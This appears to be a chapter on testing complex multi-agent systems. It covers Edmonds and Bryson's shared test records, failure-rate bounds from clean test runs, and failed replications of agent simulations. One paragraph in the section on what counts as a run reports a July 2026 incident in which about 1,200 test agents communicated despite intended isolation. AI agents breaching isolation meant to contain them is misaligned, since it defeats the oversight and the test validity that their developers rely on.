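Edmonds and Bryson conclude that the intended behaviour of a complex system is only a hypothesis about what it will do. They think this hypothesis is sensible to test first but likely to be wrong, and that engineers should test it against other explanations of what they observe.

The proposal also includes a way to reuse code without a proof that it works. Anyone who publishes code, whether for a single agent or a whole group, would include hypotheses about its behaviour. Other people must be able to test each hypothesis by running the code, and the code should be unlikely to pass by luck. Each test would come with a record of the settings tried, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. Developers could then see whether anyone had tested the properties they need under the conditions they expect. If not, they could run more tests and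 add the results, or choose other code.

The GASP system that adds two numbers shows how this could help. A record might state that the system gave the right sum for all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100. Someone who needs to add zero would see from the record that nobody had tested it, try it, and immediately find that the answer is too large by one.

Edmonds and Bryson give the example of a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for a solution by simulated evolution. Because the algorithm relies on chance, it is hard to prove much about its speed except in artificially simple cases. The algorithm's record might include the probability D(n, m, t) that a population of m candidates, with a mutation rate of 10%, finds the single solution to a random problem of size n within t generations.

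The entry has to state the kind of problem because a record of good results can help a designer only if their problem resembles those in the record. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does well on one kind of problem must do worse on another. Edmonds and Bryson suggest that researchers could also propose and test hypotheses about which features of a problem lead to good results.

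The paper compares its proposed system of shared records with the way volunteers develop Linux, the free operating system, except that people's trust in the code would rest on published results. It also points out that experimental science has produced knowledge reliable enough to build spacecraft. That comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, since spacecraft engineers rely on physical laws that stay the same from one mission to the next. The paper does not test whether shared records would make software more reliable.

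### Transparency, redundancy, adaptability and testing

Edmonds and Bryson say that researchers had put most of their effort into five strategies: abstraction, automation, standardisation, modularity (dividing a system into separate parts) and formalisation. They want to strengthen four others.

One is transparency, meaning that people can understand and control a part of the system using a simple model or analogy. The model can be incomplete, giving only probabilities or only ruling out certain outcomes, as the proof about 01010 does for rule 110. Edmonds and Bryson think the idea of an "agent" is useful mainly as an analogy, because it lets programmers apply what they know about people. But they admit that little is known about how people's individual traits affect their ability to organise. The analogy can also mislead. In the naming game, the share of dissenters needed to overturn a convention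 could be far lower or far higher for language-model agents than for people.

Redundancy means having several processes that can each do the job, in case one fails. Edmonds and Bryson stress that the processes must differ. If three methods each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail at once only 0.1% of the time. Three identical copies that always fail in the same situations all fail at once 10% of the time. For three agents running the same language model, the rate is probably between 0.1% and 10%.

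Adaptability lets a system cope with situations that its designer did not foresee, but it may also lead the system to behave in unexpected ways. Restricting agents until one can prove what they will do may remove the flexibility they need. Winikoff quotes a 2005 survey of agent technology that calls finding the right balance between adaptability and predictability a major unsolved challenge.

The last strategy, and the one Edmonds and Bryson emphasize most, is testing. They want testers to explore what a system does and form new hypotheses as they go, as well as check whether it works as intended. Winikoff quotes a report on commercial agent systems, for which extensive testing was mandatory but difficult, partly because the systems "often yield surprises". Besides testing, he lists correctness proofs, model checking and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for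 a particular use) as areas for work.

### Fromm's artificial worlds

Fromm, writing two years later, makes the broader claim that an agent system can be so complex that it is a small world with its own laws, and that engineers should study it by the scientific method, as if it were part of nature. In the Game of Life, for example, people had to discover which patterns blink, travel or stay still before they could combine them into larger machines.

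Fromm agrees with Edmonds and Bryson that testable hypotheses are needed, but insists that an experimental approach alone "is not enough". Except in very simple systems, there are too many possible rules to try them all. The designer must therefore start from the desired result, work out which roles and interactions could produce it, and only then run the system to see whether they do. The designer then uses the results to revise the design and repeats the process.

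One of his examples is the self-reproducing cellular automaton. John von Neumann designed one with 29 states per cell by reasoning about it and testing a few cases by hand. Edgar Codd later designed one with only eight states, with the help of a computer. He chose some elementary behaviours that he thought he could combine into a machine that copies itself. He then defined the rule piece by piece to produce them, and went back whenever a piece had unwanted effects. Knowing which behaviours he wanted helped him narrow the search, but he still needed experiments to find out what each partial rule did.

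Fromm bases his argument on the claim that designing emergence and doing science are the same problem, since both require finding a simple rule that produces a complex pattern. But a scientist studying a real ant colony knows that the ants follow some set of rules that produces the colony's behaviour, whereas an engineer may want a pattern that no suitable set of rules can produce. Fromm acknowledges that his method cannot guarantee that a solution exists.

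He also acknowledges that the method has no precise steps, depends on experience and creativity, and gives no indication of how long the work will take. He compares it with the "graduate student algorithm", a joke about how hard it is to find the rule behind a fractal image. The algorithm is to give a student the task and a computer, lock the door, and open it when the student has finished.

Edmonds and Bryson expect less of theory than Fromm, who hopes to explain many phenomena with a few simple laws, as in physics. They think the study of agent systems may be more like zoology, with many essentially different kinds of agents and teams and no single theory that covers them all. If so, researchers may have to observe and classify a great many systems before they can generalise.

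### What a clean series of tests establishes

Tests can support precise statements about a system that nobody understands. Suppose it fails with probability p on each run, and that runs are independent. The probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean series, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

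The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The 0.25% bound after 1,200 clean runs means that if the system failed more often than that, a clean series this long would occur less than 5% of the time. The true failure rate may be lower, or even zero. Whether 0.25% is low enough depends on how people use the system. At that rate, a system that runs a thousand times a day would fail two or three times daily.

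Estimating a probability precisely takes more runs. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the share of failures in n independent runs differs from the true probability by ε or more. That chance is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

To estimate the true probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.01 and the whole expression to 0.05. This gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Each score in the scaling study of agent teams is based on 20 tasks, and with 20 runs the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within about 30 percentage points, at the same confidence level. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for every possible probability and every n. The usual normal approximation would require at most about 9,600 runs for a margin of 0.01.

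Neither calculation depends on how complicated the system is. Forty robots running the alpha algorithm have far too many joint states for a model checker to examine one by one, but 18,400 simulated runs are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point, how often a robot is out of contact at the end of an hour. The test needs a time limit because no finite test can show that a robot will never return.

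#### What counts as a run

Both bounds require independent runs, where a run is one trial of the whole system. If 50 robots complete 24 trials together without a collision, that counts as 24 runs, not 1,200, because the robots in a trial affect one another. The upper bound on the chance of a collision in a trial is then about 12%.

Even agents in separate trials may not be independent. In July 2026, about 1,200 test agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to the research organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. Their runs were therefore not 1,200 independent runs, and putting 1,200 into either formula would be a mistake.

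How much this matters depends on how strongly the outcomes are correlated. If every pair of runs had a correlation of only 0.01, a failure rate estimated from 1,200 runs would be about as precise as one from 92 independent runs. If all the agents succeed or fail together, 1,200 successes provide only as much evidence as one success, which rules out only failure rates above 95%. Nobody has measured the correlation for the agents in the July incident, so the equivalent number of independent runs is unknown.

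Edmonds and Bryson's principle also applies to the test itself. The agents' isolation was part of the design, so it was also a hypothesis that needed checking. Testers who rely on either bound should look for signs of contact between runs and for anything else the runs share. A fault in a shared language model or simulator could affect every run without any communication between them.

#### Rare disasters

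Suppose a trading program gains $1 on an ordinary day but loses $10,000 on a crash day, and a crash happens on average once every 2,500 trading days, or about ten years. The program loses about $3 a day on average. But a test of 1,200 trading days, almost five years, has a 62% chance of including no crash, in which case the program would show a profit every day.

The statistics are correct. After 1,200 days without a crash, the upper bound on the chance of a crash is 0.25% a day, which is more than six times the true rate. The tester would be wrong to treat 0.25% as negligible when the loss is so large. To show with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once in 2,500 days, the tester would need about 7,500 days without a crash, or 30 years of trading, and the market would change in that time.

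It is often better to look for disasters deliberately, for example by removing most of the buyers from a simulated market, which can reveal a failure in an afternoon. To calculate the failure rate in ordinary use, the tester needs to know both how often these extreme runs fail and how often buyers disappear in practice. Such disappearances are rare, so data on them are scarce.

### When replications disagree

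Running a simulation many times shows how that program behaves, but another implementation of the same model may behave differently. Edmonds and Hales (2003) tested this in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, using a model of cooperation that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod published in *Nature* in 2001.

The model has 100 agents, each with a "tag" between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. When an agent meets another, it makes a donation if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. A donation lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Each generation, the program compares every agent with another chosen at random, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. Mutations sometimes change tags and tolerances. Agents often ended up donating, although no agent remembers or repays a donation. Riolo and colleagues took this to show that cooperation does not require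 reciprocity.

Edmonds and Hales produced two independent versions of the program. When each agent had three chances to donate per generation, both versions agreed closely with the original. When each had two chances, agents donated 42.6% of the time in both new versions but only 4.3% in the original. The cause was a detail that the published description left out, namely what happens when two agents have the same score. These are the donation rates for several versions of the rules:

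| Version | Two chances to donate | Three chances to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Tie: either agent reproduces, at random | 42.6% | 73.7% |
| Tie: the current agent reproduces | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| Tie: the other agent reproduces | 49.6% | 73.7% |
| Donate only if the difference is less than the tolerance, not equal to it | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random tie-breaking, with slight noise when tags are copied | 3.1% | 4.0% |

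The third row matches the published results almost exactly. Ties probably matter because agents that have neither given nor received all score zero. If the current agent always survives a tie, nothing changes, but if the other agent sometimes replaces it, copies of the same agent can spread by chance and then start donating to one another.

The last two rows raise a more serious problem. If agents with similar tags were cooperating, it should make little difference whether the rule uses "less than" or "no more than", or whether there are tiny differences between the tags of parents and offspring. Either change almost eliminated donation. Edmonds and Hales concluded that nearly all donations were between agents with identical tags, which have to donate to each other even when their tolerance is zero. The model therefore supports only the narrower claim that compulsory donation between exact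 copies can sustain cooperation, provided that agents can copy themselves exactly.

This came to light only because someone wrote a second program from the same description and made a different choice about ties. More runs of the original program would not have revealed it. Edmonds and Hales averaged 30 runs of 30,000 generations for each setting, so chance can hardly explain a gap between 4% and 43%.

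Edmonds and Hales conclude that nobody should trust the results of a simulation until others have replicated it. Their study supports the experimental method, since an experiment found the fault. It also supports formal specification, because the original description was in ordinary English, and anyone writing it formally would have had to decide what happens in a tie.

A second case is Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms develop. *Appearances can be deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) shows that the model can produce the opposite results when it is run for longer, when some of its parameters are changed slightly, or when arbitrary assumptions are changed. Axelrod himself supported such checks, and his *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (2003) particularly emphasizes replicating other people's simulations. It describes simulation as a third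 way of doing science, alongside induction and deduction.

Hales, Rouchier and Edmonds (2003), in *Model-To-Model Analysis*, complained that researchers rarely compared agent models or built on one another's. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, found that, apart from a few classics, most agent models had never been replicated by anyone but their developers. This lack of interest was a practical obstacle to the scheme of shared test records, which assumes that many people will contribute results.

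### Results that may not carry over

A test record can't list settings that its authors never thought of as settings. A record for the donation model would have listed the cost of donating and the number of chances to donate, but probably not the rule for ties. That omission would not have affected someone who reused the code unchanged, because the code fixes the rule, but it could have misled someone who reused only the idea. Edmonds and Bryson intended their records for both kinds of user.

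Edmonds and Bryson's own account of analytic complexity creates another difficulty for their proposal. If a part behaves differently once it belongs to a larger system, hypotheses tested on the part alone may fail there. The tests of the hospital's booking program were accurate, but they were run in a setting where no staff stood to gain by marking patients as urgent. Edmonds and Bryson could reply that developers should repeat the tests inside the new system. That is good advice, but the record was supposed to save developers that work, so repeating the tests removes part of its benefit.

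Replacing a component can also make a record obsolete. The scaling study's equation predicted the wrong team structure for all three newer language models it was tested on. A company that gets its language model from a supplier may have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and a precise estimate takes thousands of runs each time.

Systems that adapt while in use make this harder still, because the system in use today may differ from the one that passed the tests last month. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, argue that every step of testing must then become adaptive too. Edmonds and Bryson want more adaptability and more testing, but greater adaptability makes test results go out of date sooner. A designer can limit the problem by freezing the system between rounds of testing, but the system is less able to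 respond to change while frozen.
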